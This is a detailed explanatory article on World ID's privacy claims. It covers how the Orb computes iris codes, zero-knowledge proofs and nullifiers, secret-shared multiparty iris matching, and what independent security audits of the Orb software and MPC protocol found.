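# Alex Blania's privacy claims for World ID: zero-knowledge proofs and the handling of iris codes

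## What Blania claims and how a World ID sign-up works

World ID is a digital credential which shows that its holder is human and has signed up only once. To get one, a person stands in front of an Orb, a chrome sphere that photographs the face and both irises. The project launched in July 2023 as Worldcoin and took the name World in October 2024. Alex Blania co-founded it with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Max Novendstern. Blania leads Tools for Humanity, the company that builds the Orb and much of the software. He said in *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025), a July episode of the Bankless podcast, that about 14 million people had verified at an Orb.

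To refuse second sign-ups, the system has to keep something about every eye it has scanned, and people who distrust the project want to know what it keeps and who holds it. Blania makes four claims in response. He says the project does not keep the pictures it takes, and that there is no central database of iris codes, the strings of bits that software computes from pictures of irises. He also says that apps cannot use a World ID to track a person, and that outsiders can check the system's code. His wording of these claims has varied over the years, and the system has also changed.

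In Blania's statements, "we" refers to two organisations. Tools for Humanity is an American company with a German subsidiary, and at launch it also ran the service that compares iris codes. The World Foundation, formerly the Worldcoin Foundation, has been legally responsible for the project's data since July 2023. In a late 2023 talk at the OpenAI Forum, which OpenAI published, Blania described the foundation as a nonprofit that holds all the intellectual property and that he does not control. His statements about the company's holdings therefore do not necessarily apply to the foundation's.

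### Why Blania thinks people will need it

Blania studied industrial engineering and physics at Erlangen-Nuremberg, and physics at Caltech, before he joined Altman's project. He bases his case for the project on a prediction, which he made on Bankless, that AI would drive "way north of 99%" of everything that happens on the internet. He welcomes most of that, but he worries about persuasion by machines that pass for people, and about one person running thousands of accounts. TBPN Digest's *Alex Blania on Worldcoin's US launch* (2025) summarises his remedy, which is that a verified human could authorise one AI agent to act on their behalf but could not use the credential to create thousands.

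Blania considered other ways to tell people apart. Government documents leave out much of the world and, in his view, put online anonymity at risk. Reputation within a social network fails once money is at stake, because fake accounts can vouch for each other, so that left biometrics. A phone that unlocks by face compares the face in front of it with one stored face, whereas World ID has to compare each newcomer with everyone already in the system. At the OpenAI Forum, Blania called this jump "exponential", which overstates it, since the total number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the membership. His practical point still holds, because even a small error rate produces many errors over millions of comparisons. He ruled out faces and fingerprints for that reason in an early interview, Blockworks' *Proving ‘Humanness’ Is No Easy Task on the Internet*.

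### From the Orb to the phone

Blania has walked through the sign-up several times, and the project's cryptographers have published the matching procedure. Together the accounts give this sequence:

1. The person installs World App, which creates a pair of cryptographic keys for the World ID. The private key stays on the phone. The phone passes the public key to the Orb by showing it a QR code.
2. The Orb takes pictures in visible and infrared light. Neural networks on the device check that it is looking at a live human being. The company's own testers have tried to fool it with mannequins and animal eyes.
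3. From the infrared pictures the Orb computes an iris code for each eye, and with it a mask, a second string that marks which bits are usable. Eyelashes, for instance, spoil some of them. In the deployed system that Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, describe, a code has 12,800 bits.
4. The codes go off for the uniqueness check, a comparison with every code already enrolled. At launch they went whole to a central server. Under the newer design the Orb splits each code among several parties, none of which can read it alone.
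5. If nothing matches, the system enrols the new codes and adds the person's public key to a Merkle tree, a data structure that condenses a long list into one short value. The phone can later prove to an app that its key is on the list without revealing which entry it is.
6. The Orb sends the pictures to the person's phone, with a digital signature that shows where they came from, and deletes its own copies.

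Blania says the visit takes about 20 seconds. The last step dates from 2024, and World ID for Zoom now uses the Orb's signed picture. According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), the system compares that picture with a fresh selfie and with frames from the video call, and shows a badge if all of them match.

### Why an iris code is not a hash

Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, interviewed Blania at the OpenAI Forum. Brundage said that the biometric data never leaves the device and that "it's just a hash", and asked why anyone should believe this. Blania answered the question about trust but did not correct the description, which is wrong.

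A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length, and changing one bit of the input produces an entirely different string. A website can store only the hash of a password, because the same password always gives the same hash. But two pictures of the same eye are never identical, because the eyelids move, the light changes, the head tilts, and the eye itself can roll in its socket by almost 15 degrees, according to *Quick Primer*, a University of Cambridge introduction to iris recognition. Two iris codes from one eye therefore differ in some bits, so their hashes would be entirely different, and a database of such hashes would not stop the same person from enrolling repeatedly.

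So the system has to measure how close two codes are. It counts the bits in which they differ, leaves out any bit that either mask marks as unusable, and divides by the number of bits that remain. This is the Hamming distance, here as a fraction. Ha, Hanrot and colleagues (2026), in *Private Iris Recognition with High-Performance FHE*, write it for codes c₁ and c₂ with masks m₁ and m₂ in a form equivalent to

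distance = ‖(c₁ ⊕ c₂) ∧ m₁ ∧ m₂‖ / ‖m₁ ∧ m₂‖

where ⊕ marks the positions in which the codes differ, ∧ keeps only positions that count in both strings, and the double bars count the ones. Take two codes of eight bits, with an eyelash over the sixth:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second scan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
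| Usable? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Counts as a difference? | no | no | yes | no | no | – | no | no |

The codes differ in the third and sixth positions, but the sixth does not count. That leaves 1 difference in 7 usable bits, a distance of 0.14.

With so few bits, a low score means little. Two strings of seven coin tosses will differ in at most one place about once in sixteen tries. Real codes are long enough to make such chance matches very rare. Codes from different eyes disagree in about half their bits, and according to *Quick Primer*, 99 percent of their scores lie between 0.4 and 0.5. Codes from the same eye score much lower, provided the software aligns them. World's system therefore tries each new code at 31 slightly different rotations. It also checks both eyes.

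The cutoff between "same eye" and "different eye" is a choice. The algorithm that Bloemen and colleagues print gives it as a parameter, MATCH_RATIO, rather than a number. A higher cutoff rejects more honest newcomers whose eyes happen to resemble someone else's, and a lower one lets more people sign up twice. For iris codes in general, *Quick Primer* puts the chance of a false match at one in a billion per comparison when the cutoff is 0.30. Checking a newcomer's two eyes against 14 million members takes 28 million comparisons, so if the general figure held for World's codes, nearly 3 percent of honest newcomers would be rejected. *Quick Primer* also notes that lowering the cutoff by as little as 0.01 massively reduces false matches, so a large system has good reason to set it below 0.30.

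Whoever compares iris codes needs data that preserves how similar two codes are, and a hash removes that similarity by design. Some schemes correct the noise first and then hash the result, but an attacker might still recover the code by trying candidates until one fits. A plain iris code is more exposed, because anyone who has the database and a good enough picture of a person's iris can compute a code from the picture and look for a match.

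### The claims, year by year

In 2023, Blania told the OpenAI Forum that "the images are not stored by default" and that users could choose to submit them to help improve the system. Moments later he summed this up less carefully as "no data custody", although the company's own name for the opt-in was Data Custody. According to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users and eliminates option allowing for storage* (2024), people signing up could either have the Orb delete their biometric data straight after verification or let the project encrypt and store it, so the project did keep pictures of those who chose storage.

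On 22 March 2024 the project announced Personal Custody in its place. Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024) explained that the company would stop offering Data Custody during the Orb visit, so that people could learn about the project before deciding whether to share anything. The pictures, their metadata and the data derived from them would go to the user's phone. The Defiant's *Worldcoin Addresses Privacy Concerns With New Personal Custody Feature* reported that the user can delete them there. FXStreet (2024) noted that users could still opt in to sharing, and later that year Damien Kieran, then chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, said storage happens only with such consent. After the change, people would no longer be asked to share data while standing at the Orb, often expecting a token payment.

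Personal Custody also didn't change where the iris codes were stored. FXStreet overstated the change when it reported that Worldcoin would no longer store biometric information from its users. Two months later, Bloemen and colleagues, two of them from the Worldcoin Foundation, still described a system that enforced uniqueness by keeping iris codes in a database on a central server.

Blania told Blockworks, "We don't have a database of biometric data or anything," but explained in the same interview that a signed embedding, the numerical code computed from the picture, does leave the device. He was more forthcoming at the OpenAI Forum, where he said the Orb sends the iris code "right now to a centralized backend". This is consistent with his claim about the database only if an iris code is not biometric data, and the Bavarian data protection authority later disputed the project's position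 on what the codes are. Kieran took a similar line for the company in The Straits Times' *Queues spotted in S’pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*, saying that nobody could trace the code back to the user and that "it is just ones and zeroes", which is also true of every digital photograph. The article mistakenly calls the technique a zero-knowledge proof, which is a different tool that applies only when someone uses a World ID.

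By 2025 Blania had a better basis for the claim. The International Association of Privacy Professionals reported that the pitch at its Global Privacy Summit that year was that people's information sits in a multiparty computation system, not in a single database. In July Blania told Bankless that there was "no central storage of any information". This claim, which was not true of the system at launch, is about the split codes and depends on the separation of the parties that hold them.

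His third claim, about anonymity, has changed least. In 2023 he said users were "not traceable between the actions and between the platforms". In 2025 he said they were "fully anonymous to the platform" and stayed anonymous between platforms too. In the Blockworks interview he had used the word "pseudonymous", which is more exact because an app that allows one account per human has to recognise a person who comes back, even if it never learns who that person is.

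Blania gave the most useful version of his privacy claim when a Bankless host asked what the company could hand to a government agency. He listed the user's financial transactions, which are public on the blockchain anyway, and records of app use, such as when the person was online and which screens they opened. He said the company could not hand over biometrics or the places where someone had used their World ID, because all of that stays on the phone. His answer covered only what Tools for Humanity itself could give, not what the foundation or the parties that hold the split codes could. By listing app-use records, he also conceded that anonymity towards other companies' apps does not extend to behaviour inside World App.

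As for outside checks, Blania called the project open-source in the Blockworks interview, but told the OpenAI Forum that "fully open sourcing the whole stack" had not happened yet. Most of the hardware designs were public, but the security-critical parts were not. ForkLog reported the release of code for the main components of the Orb's software in March 2024, and Bloemen and colleagues published their matching software that spring. In September 2026 the project released tools for building zero-knowledge proofs into age checks and other identity products, McConvey (2026) reports in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*. A month later Blania presented World ID for Zoom at the Money20/20 finance conference. This time, according to Torpey, his chief product officer, Tiago Sada, cited the open code as the reason people need not hand their photos to anyone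 at World.

Published code shows what an Orb is supposed to do, but not whether a particular Orb runs that code. Brundage raised this problem in 2023 when he asked what would happen if someone swapped the device. Blania replied that the project could cancel World IDs from a bad Orb, and that he planned to pay audit firms in each country to check the devices and shut down any that failed.

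## The technical case: zero-knowledge proofs and split iris codes

Even if the Orb works as claimed, the project still has to protect the record of where people use their World IDs and the iris codes that stop them from signing up twice. Zero-knowledge proofs keep apps from learning whose World ID they are looking at, and secret sharing keeps any single organisation from reading the iris codes.

### The original design

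The first versions of World ID ran on Semaphore, an open-source protocol from the Ethereum Foundation, as The Block (2026) notes. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and gives away nothing else. In Semaphore the statement is roughly "I know the secret behind one entry on this public list, and this number comes from the same secret." The phone gets there in four steps:

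1. It picks a random secret, s, as the World ID's private key. The public key is a hash of s, called the identity commitment, from which nobody can work back to s.
2. The project adds the commitment to its Merkle tree. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value remains, the root.
3. To show that a commitment is in the tree, the phone needs only the neighbouring hash at each level, which makes 24 hashes for a tree with room for 16 million people. Showing them openly would give away the entry's position, so the phone feeds them into the proof as private inputs, together with s.
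4. The phone computes a nullifier, N = H(scope, s), where H is a hash function and the scope is a public value. Worldcoin derived it from the app's ID and the name of the action, such as a vote or a sign-in. The proof shows that the s behind N is also the s behind the entry in the tree.

The app receives the root, the scope, the nullifier and the proof. It learns that some member of the tree is performing this action, but not which one. It also learns whether that member has performed the action before, because the same secret and scope always give the same nullifier. A second app has a different scope and gets a different nullifier, so two apps that pool their records cannot match people by nullifier. They can still match people who give both apps the same e-mail address or crypto wallet. An app that uses one action for every sign-in gets a lasting pseudonym for each visitor.

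Users did have to trust one service, the indexing service that a phone normally asks for those neighbouring hashes. WorldDAO's *Footnotes*, part of a copy of the project's white paper, says this takes some trust because the phone has to show the service its commitment. The service can then tell that a particular member is preparing a proof, though not for which app. The white paper also discusses private information retrieval, which lets a client fetch a record without revealing which one, but even the best methods would have taken 10 seconds of multi-core computing per request. The World Foundation's *World ID* code repository now says that people may run their own indexer or read the blockchain directly.

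According to L2BEAT's *Worldcoin Semaphore*, the proofs also relied on a trusted setup, in which participants generate public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers. Anyone who held all the secret numbers could forge proofs of membership. Forged proofs would let bots into the system but would not reveal anyone's identity.

The zero-knowledge proofs don't protect the stored iris codes. Their private inputs are a secret from the phone and a path through the tree, and no iris code goes into them. At launch, a thief who copied the central server would have had every iris code, however good the proofs were. Press accounts often suggest that the proofs do protect the codes. The Straits Times and an article reposted on longform.social, for example, both wrongly state that the uniqueness check itself uses zero-knowledge proofs.

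### What World ID 4.0 changed

The weak point of the Semaphore design is the secret s. App IDs and actions are public, so anyone who steals s from a phone can compute the nullifiers H(scope, s) for every app and look for them in the apps' records. Those records are also public when apps check proofs on a blockchain. TACEO, an Austrian company that builds cryptography for World ID, points out that a single leak of s therefore exposes every past nullifier and links the person's whole history.

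Relying on one key was also awkward when people lost their phones. If nullifiers are derived from the key, a replacement key produces new ones, and its owner can claim everything a second time.

Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the project presented World ID 4.0 in San Francisco on 17 April 2026. A World ID is now an account in a public registry on World Chain, the project's own blockchain. Coinlive reports that an account can have several keys, which users can replace or revoke, and that users can appoint a recovery agent in case they lose their keys. The registry still uses a Merkle tree, and the phone still proves membership without revealing the user's entry.

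The nullifier no longer comes from the phone alone. World's code documentation describes it as a one-time identifier derived from the user, the app and the action. The phone makes it together with a network of outside nodes, using an oblivious pseudorandom function. The nodes hold a key, k, in pieces, so that no node has the whole of it. TACEO describes the exchange:

1. The phone turns its input into a point P on an elliptic curve, multiplies it by a fresh random number b, and sends b·P to the nodes. Because b is random, they cannot recover P.
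2. Each node applies its piece of k. The phone combines enough of the answers to get k·b·P.
3. The phone removes b, which leaves k·P, and hashes the result into the nullifier. The nodes also supply a proof that they used the right key.

Under 4.0, somebody who steals a phone's key can no longer recompute old nullifiers, because that also requires k. Mobile ID World credits the new nullifiers with preventing correlation between sites, but the old ones also did that as long as s stayed secret. Apps can still recognise returning visitors, because World's code includes session identifiers that an app may reuse.

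In exchange, users have to trust the nodes. Under Semaphore, a phone computed its nullifier without contacting anyone. Now the request to the nodes carries the app's ID, the action and the time, according to World's client code on the documentation site docs.rs. A zero-knowledge proof inside the request hides the account, so the request reveals that somebody is using World ID with a given app but not who. The nodes also receive the network address the request comes from, unless an intermediary hides it. If too few nodes are online, nobody can make a nullifier.

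It is less clear what the nodes could do if they colluded. TACEO says that tracing a user requires that user's key as well as a majority of the operators. The Ethereum Foundation, describing the general pattern, warns that enough colluding nodes can reconstruct all nullifiers. Which of them is right about World ID depends on whether outsiders can guess the input used to compute a nullifier. That input cannot include a replaceable key, because changing the key would change the nullifiers. If "the user" in World's documentation means a public account number, colluding nodes could try every account without needing anyone's key.

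A higher threshold makes collusion harder and adds little delay. In TACEO's illustrative example of 13 servers around the world, waiting for 7 answers takes about 0.31 seconds and waiting for 9 takes about 0.51 seconds. World's own threshold may differ.

In September 2026, World released ProveKit, a toolkit for age checks and similar proofs. Unchained reports that it makes proofs on the user's own phone or browser, whereas in a delegated system a server makes them and sees the inputs. ProveKit needs no trusted setup and is designed to withstand quantum computers. World told The Block that it is also exploring support for Groth16, the proof system behind the Semaphore version, because blockchains can check its proofs cheaply. But Groth16 needs a trusted setup, and someone with a large quantum computer could forge its proofs.

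### Splitting a code

On 15 May 2024 the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved the existing iris codes into a secure multiparty computation system, in which several parties compute on data that none of them can read in full. It said it had then securely deleted the old system, including its codes. CriptoNoticias (2024) quotes the project as saying that the new system went into production in March and the old one disappeared in May, which means the whole and split codes both existed for some weeks.

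The splitting rests on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 1. The Orb picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 1 + 3x. It gives each of three parties the height of the line at one point, keeping only the remainder after division by 7:

| Party | x | 1 + 3x | Share (modulo 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 3 |

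Any two parties can recover the secret. For example, B's share is A's share plus −4, which is the same as 3 modulo 7, so the slope of the line is 3. Subtracting the slope from A's share gives the secret, 4 − 3 = 1.

Party A has only the number 4. The secret could be 0 with slope 4, 1 with slope 3, 2 with slope 2, and so on through all seven values. The Orb picked the slope at random, so A's share makes none of them more likely than before. More computing power, even a quantum computer, would not help A. This is the "perfect secrecy" in the foundation's announcement. It is mathematically guaranteed for one share, but anyone with two shares can work out the secret.

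The foundation's data protection officer, Jannick Preiwisch, said it had deleted the old codes "by permanently encrypting them to SMPC shares". If the deletion went as described, the whole copies are gone. But "permanently" is too strong, because the shares together still contain the codes' information, which the uniqueness check needs, and enough share-holders acting together could reconstruct it.

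### Matching eyes that nobody can see

The hard part is comparing codes without reassembling them. Bloemen and colleagues start by rewriting the bits. A usable 0 becomes 1, a usable 1 becomes −1, and a bit that the mask rules out becomes 0. Multiplying two codes position by position then gives 1 where they agree, −1 where they differ and 0 where the comparison doesn't count. For the two eight-bit codes from the earlier example, with the eyelash over the sixth position:

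| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Second scan | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The products add up to 5, which is six agreements minus one difference. This sum is the dot product of the two codes. With u usable bits and a cutoff of r, the distance is below r exactly when

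dot product > (1 − 2r) · u

With an illustrative cutoff of 0.30 and seven usable bits, the right-hand side is 2.8, so the two scans count as the same eye.

The parties can compute a dot product directly on their shares. For example, the earlier secret, 1, has shares 4, 0 and 3. A second secret, −1, is 6 modulo 7, and its shares on the line 6 + 2x are 1, 3 and 5. Each party multiplies its own two shares, which gives 4, 0 and 1 modulo 7. Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, so it takes all three products to find the parabola's value at x = 0. The formula for that value gives 3×4 − 3×0 + 1×1 = 13, which is 6 modulo 7, or −1. The parties therefore get the correct product of 1 and −1 without any of them seeing either number.

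To compare whole codes, each party adds up its products over all positions before sending anything, so comparing 12,800 bits takes no more communication than a single multiplication. Bloemen and colleagues calculate that, for a database of a million codes, this cuts the traffic for the distance step from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes. The deployed version works modulo 65,536, where Shamir's method fails because numbers can't be divided by even numbers. The designers solve this by packing the bits in pairs into a larger number system, which has just enough room for three parties.

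The parties then test each dot product against the cutoff, again on shares, and can merge all the answers into one yes or no, so that the output shows only whether the newcomer matches anyone, not whom. The paper's first protocol let all parties read the masks, but its second splits them into shares too.

Systems of this kind had been too slow to use. Janus, an earlier design for preventing double registration in humanitarian aid, made about 400 comparisons a second with much shorter codes. The new protocol makes 690,000 a second on one processor core, and 4.29 billion with eight Nvidia H100 chips for each of the three parties. In that larger test, the system checked both eyes of 32 people, in every rotation, against 4.2 million stored codes in just under two seconds. At the same speed it could check about four newcomers a second against 18 million members, the number TACEO gave for World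 ID in March 2026. The project had asked for ten a second, which would take more machines per party at its present size. The protocol is still an engineering achievement, and it removed the best excuse for keeping whole codes on one server.

The proof of privacy assumes an honest majority, meaning that at most one of the three parties is corrupt. It also assumes that the parties are semi-honest, so even a corrupt party runs the protocol as written, though it may try to learn from what it sees. Bloemen and colleagues say that stronger versions are possible, and they publish preliminary experiments with them.

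Speed also favours keeping the parties' computers close together. The test ran on machines rented from Amazon's cloud service, and the paper's expected setup puts the parties' computers in one data centre with very fast links. If a deployment follows that plan, the cloud company has physical access to all three sets of shares, whatever the parties have promised one another.

### Who holds the shares

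When the foundation made its announcement in spring 2024, two parties held the shares. Assuming one share reveals nothing, both holders were needed to rebuild a code. The later three-party design made fast multiplication possible. Its shares are points on a line, so any two are enough to rebuild a code. Stealing a code would still take two colluding holders, but three different pairs could now do it instead of one, so adding the third party did not make the codes harder to steal.

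The project can improve its choice of holders. In 2025 it named Nethermind, a blockchain infrastructure company, and three universities: Erlangen-Nuremberg (where Blania studied), KAIST in South Korea, and Berkeley. Two institutions of this kind are much less likely to conspire than two firms with a stake in the project, and they answer to courts in different countries.

Adding parties does not in itself make the codes safer, though. If four parties hold points on the same kind of line, any two of them can rebuild a code. To require three colluders, the project would have to hide each code on a parabola. Multiplying two parabolas gives a curve that takes five points to determine, so this method of multiplying would need at least five parties.

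TACEO published a newer list of operators when it opened its network to other customers in March 2026. It includes Nethermind, P2P.org, InfStones, the Czech Technical University in Prague and Graz University of Technology. TACEO calls the operators independent, but its founders came from the Graz university and its chief scientist is a professor there, according to The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation* (2026).

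TACEO's list of operators does not show who holds the iris shares today, or whether rebuilding a code still takes only two of them. The list covers the whole network without identifying which nodes work for World, and TACEO says that each service has separate keys and governance. The nullifier service, which World uses, handles no iris codes. At the launch, TACEO described its identity-matching service, which is meant for biometric data, as still "in active integration". Of the four holders named in 2025, only Nethermind is among the operators TACEO named at the launch.

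## What outside security experts tested and found

Two security companies, both hired by the project, have reviewed the code behind these designs in detail. Trail of Bits, from New York, examined the Orb's software. Least Authority, from Berlin, examined the cryptography, and its first report, *Worldcoin Protocol Cryptography Security Audit Report* (2023), came out in the month of the launch. Academic researchers have also compared World ID's published designs with other systems, but without access to the live service.

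### The Orb's software in the summer of 2023

Tools for Humanity hired Trail of Bits on behalf of the foundation. Three consultants worked from 7 to 26 August 2023, six engineer-weeks in all, with the source code and remote access to two Orbs. Czarnota, Cygan and Leightcap (2024), in *Worldcoin Orb AppSec Code Review*, tested four of the company's claims:

1. **In a default sign-up, the iris code is the only personal data that leaves the Orb, and no personal data stays on its disk.** The reviewers found no exception. The Orb also sent an ID for the user, the operator and the device.
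2. **If a user opts in to storage, the Orb encrypts the pictures and cannot decrypt them again.** This held, because the Orb had only the public key. Whoever had the private key could still open the pictures.
3. **The Orb takes nothing from the phone except what is in the QR code.** The reviewers found nothing to contradict this, but they assumed good intentions and did not look for malware.
4. **The Orb handles the iris code securely.** As far as they could tell, it never wrote the code to disk and sent it only once, over an encrypted connection. To intercept it, an attacker would have needed control of one of the two root certificates that the Orb trusted, from Amazon and Google.

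The reviewers concluded that they "did not uncover vulnerabilities in the Orb's code that can be directly exploited" to break these claims. This is good evidence for Blania's statement that the Orb did not keep pictures by default. The review left out the back end, so it does not show what happened to the iris codes afterwards.

The reviewers did find 12 weaknesses. In December 2023 they went back to check the repairs:

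| Weakness | Severity | Status, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in memory could spill onto the disk if someone enabled swap space | Informational | Partly fixed |
| The Orb could misreport its free disk space | Low | Fixed |
| The source code contained an expired access token | Informational | Fixed |
| The barcode library had memory errors | High | Fixed |
| The scanner accepted barcodes other than QR codes | Medium | Fixed |
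| A crash could write memory contents to disk | Informational | Fixed |
| Any program on the Orb could use certain internal channels | Undetermined | Not fixed |
| Operating-system settings were looser than necessary | Informational | Partly fixed |
| The Orb did not check the signature on its list of updates | Informational | Fixed |
| Web connections had loose security settings | Medium | Partly fixed |
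| The build process used outside tools without fixing their versions | Medium | Fixed |
| A malformed internal message could crash a program | Informational | Not fixed |

That makes seven fixed, three partly fixed and two not fixed, which matches the list on Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin* (2023) page. The full report's written summary gives five, five and two, apparently by mistake.

The serious weakness was in ZBar, the library the Orb used to read the QR code on a user's phone. The reviewers tested it with many malformed images and found that one type of barcode made it read memory it should not have. An attacker might have been able to use this flaw to run their own code on the Orb by showing it a specially made barcode, though the reviewers did not try this. The company switched to a library written in Rust, a language that prevents most errors of this kind, but in December ZBar was still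 in the code and available through a setting. The company replied that it had used the setting only for testing and that production Orbs would not have ZBar installed.

The swap-space issue bears more directly on the privacy claims. An operating system that runs short of memory can move some of its contents to a reserved area of the disk, called swap space, where they may stay indefinitely. The Orb's software did not stop eye pictures from being moved this way, but the Orb had no swap space, so they could end up there only if someone changed the configuration. Trail of Bits recommended locking the pictures into memory as a second defence, and the company had not done so by December.

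For the two unfixed items, the company's reply was "Marked as no-fix", with no reason given.

### From one version to every Orb

The reviewers read version 3.0.10, which the company had frozen on 8 July 2023. The report became public on 14 March 2024. Perala (2024) pointed out in *Worldcoin’s Biometric Data Handling is Solid, Auditor Reports* that Orbs were running version 4.0.34 by then. According to Coinlive, that version had come out on 17 January. The December check covered the repairs but not the rest of the new code.

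The project announced Personal Custody eight days after the report's release. The reviewed version did not yet send pictures to the phone, so the finding that only the iris code leaves the Orb describes a sign-up process the project has since replaced.

Even in August 2023, the review could not have shown what software a particular Orb was running. Trail of Bits and its client had agreed to exclude that question, along with the hardware, the software that starts the device, malicious employees, and the interface to the secure element, a chip that holds the Orb's signing key. The company had also modified the production Orb so that the reviewers could log in, which it said ordinary Orbs do not allow.

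Published code would let outsiders follow later changes for themselves, and the project has released a good deal of it:

- The main Orb programs are public, including the one that runs a sign-up. Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code* reports that the project also released some of the secure element's code.
- open-iris turns a picture of an eye into an iris code.
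- iris-mpc compares the split codes. The project opened its first multiparty system in May 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi party computation system*.
- The project is also opening the upgraded World ID protocol for any app to use, as Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports.

Worldcoin's *How we do open source* explains that the project keeps its fraud-detection code private, along with code that relies on other companies' software it has no licence to publish. Secrecy about fraud detection is reasonable, since publishing the code would help people fool the Orb with fake eyes. But this code processes the pictures the Orb takes, so a privacy reviewer would especially want to read it. Trail of Bits had access to the Orb's neural-network libraries but lacked the time to test them thoroughly.

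People standing in front of an Orb today can't confirm that it runs the published code. AlexaBlockchain, a crypto news site repeating the project's own release, reports that the Orb's operating system supports reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file to compare with the one in use. To make that comparison for a whole Orb, an outsider would need the private code and a way to read the software off the device, and the public has neither. The Orb signs the data it sends, but the signature only identifies the device and doesn't show which program was running on it.

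### The split codes

Least Authority first reviewed the multiparty system between 26 February and 22 March 2024, when it had two nodes. Least Authority's *MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Security Audit Report* (2024) assesses the code quality favourably and found that the code matched its specification. The specification was "hand-crafted" from parts of other protocols and had no security proof, so the reviewers assumed the design was secure without checking it and recommended that someone prove it.

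They found two small problems, which the project resolved. Some of the third-party software had known vulnerabilities, and the program divided by zero when the masks ruled out every bit in a comparison.

The nodes stored the masks unencrypted, and the queries that carried the shares were also unencrypted. Anyone who could listen in on the traffic to both nodes could have reconstructed a new user's iris code from its two shares. The project planned to encrypt the queries in its second version.

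Least Authority's final report, dated 4 April, described the code as "not yet used in production" and switched off in the sign-up service. The project told CriptoNoticias that the new system had gone into production in March. Both can be true if the project switched it on in the last days of March and the auditors did not update their text, or if the project counted a trial alongside the old server as production. In either case, the "perfect secrecy" that the foundation announced in May rested on a design its auditors had not checked. Unless the project had since added encryption, that secrecy did not cover shares on their way to the nodes.

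The second version had three nodes and also hid the masks. Least Authority reviewed it between July and September 2024. Its *SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report* (2024) reports no errors in how the version implemented the published algorithms. The project resolved four of the seven suggestions. As of November, it had only partly resolved the other three and the one formal issue, which again concerned outdated outside software. One of the open suggestions concerned the keys that protect incoming shares, because anyone with access to a node's server could read those keys. The reviewers saw no immediate risk, since such a person could already read the node's shares.

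One of the resolved items was worse than it first looked. The auditors found that the code miscalculated a counter in the cipher that scrambles data sent between nodes. While fixing this, the project's engineers discovered another bug that kept the counter at zero. This type of cipher needs the counter to advance. Otherwise, it scrambles different stretches of data in the same way, and an eavesdropper can compare them. The engineers fixed both errors.

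Least Authority made its most important criticisms outside the numbered list. The project had told the auditors that Worldcoin and Tools for Humanity operated two of the three nodes and that it had yet to choose an independent third. These two closely connected organisations could have rebuilt every iris code on their own. All three nodes were also to run on Amazon's cloud. Least Authority recommended more independent operators and more than one cloud provider. The holders that the project named in 2025 partly met the first recommendation.

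The auditors also objected to the semi-honest assumption. A hacked node might send false data to the others, and the privacy proof does not cover that case. Least Authority concluded that a single malicious node could compromise the whole protocol, so its security depends on the worst-protected server. The project said it was considering trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that let outsiders verify which program is running inside. The auditors did not check whether the project used them, because they did not review the live deployment.

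They also noticed that the code departed from the design of Bloemen and colleagues by omitting the step that merges all comparisons into a single yes or no, so the nodes may learn which stored code a newcomer matched. Least Authority asked the project to document such departures, and in November the project was still planning to do so. According to Least Authority's list of audits, a third review covered later changes to the system.

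### When the phone does the splitting

Personal Custody made it harder to improve the software that computes iris codes. After each improvement, the project has to recompute everyone's code, but the pictures are now on people's phones. A phone can do the computation, but its owner could submit a made-up code in order to sign up again. To prevent this, the project used a zero-knowledge proof that the phone had computed the new code correctly from a picture signed by an Orb. Unlike the proofs that people use to sign in to apps, this one involves iris codes.

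Least Authority's *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade Security Audit Report* (2025) covers the first attempt, which kept the picture on the phone but gave the server the whole iris code. The auditors found a critical flaw that let a dishonest user leave out parts of the proof. The server also could not distinguish left eyes from right eyes, so a user could present the same eye twice.

In the next version, the phone also split the code into three shares and proved that it had done so correctly. Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) lists nine issues, six of them critical. At least three of the critical issues would have let an attacker sign up more than once.

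One of these came from two kinds of arithmetic that did not match. In the earlier example, the secret 1 sat on the line 1 + 3x, and each share was the remainder after division by 7. Suppose that the proof system works with remainders after division by 29. Honest slopes run from 0 to 6 and never produce a height above 24, so the two systems agree. But the software did not check the size of the slope, so a cheat could pick 20:

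| Party | 1 + 20x | Remainder after division by 29 | Share the proof accepts (modulo 7) | Correct share (modulo 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 41 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 61 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The accepted shares lie on the line 2 + 5x, so the parties hold the secret 2 instead of 1. In the real system, the numbers are 65,536 and a very large prime. An attacker could have made many different codes from one eye, each with a valid proof, and none would have matched the others. The project added the missing check on the slope.

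Another flaw let a cheat use a different slope for each party, and a third flaw let a cheat prove one iris code and then split a different one. The project had resolved all nine issues by 7 March 2025. Important parts of the checking program were still missing, so the report does not show that anyone ever signed up twice this way. Least Authority recommended another audit once the project had completed the checking program and connected it to the rest of World ID.

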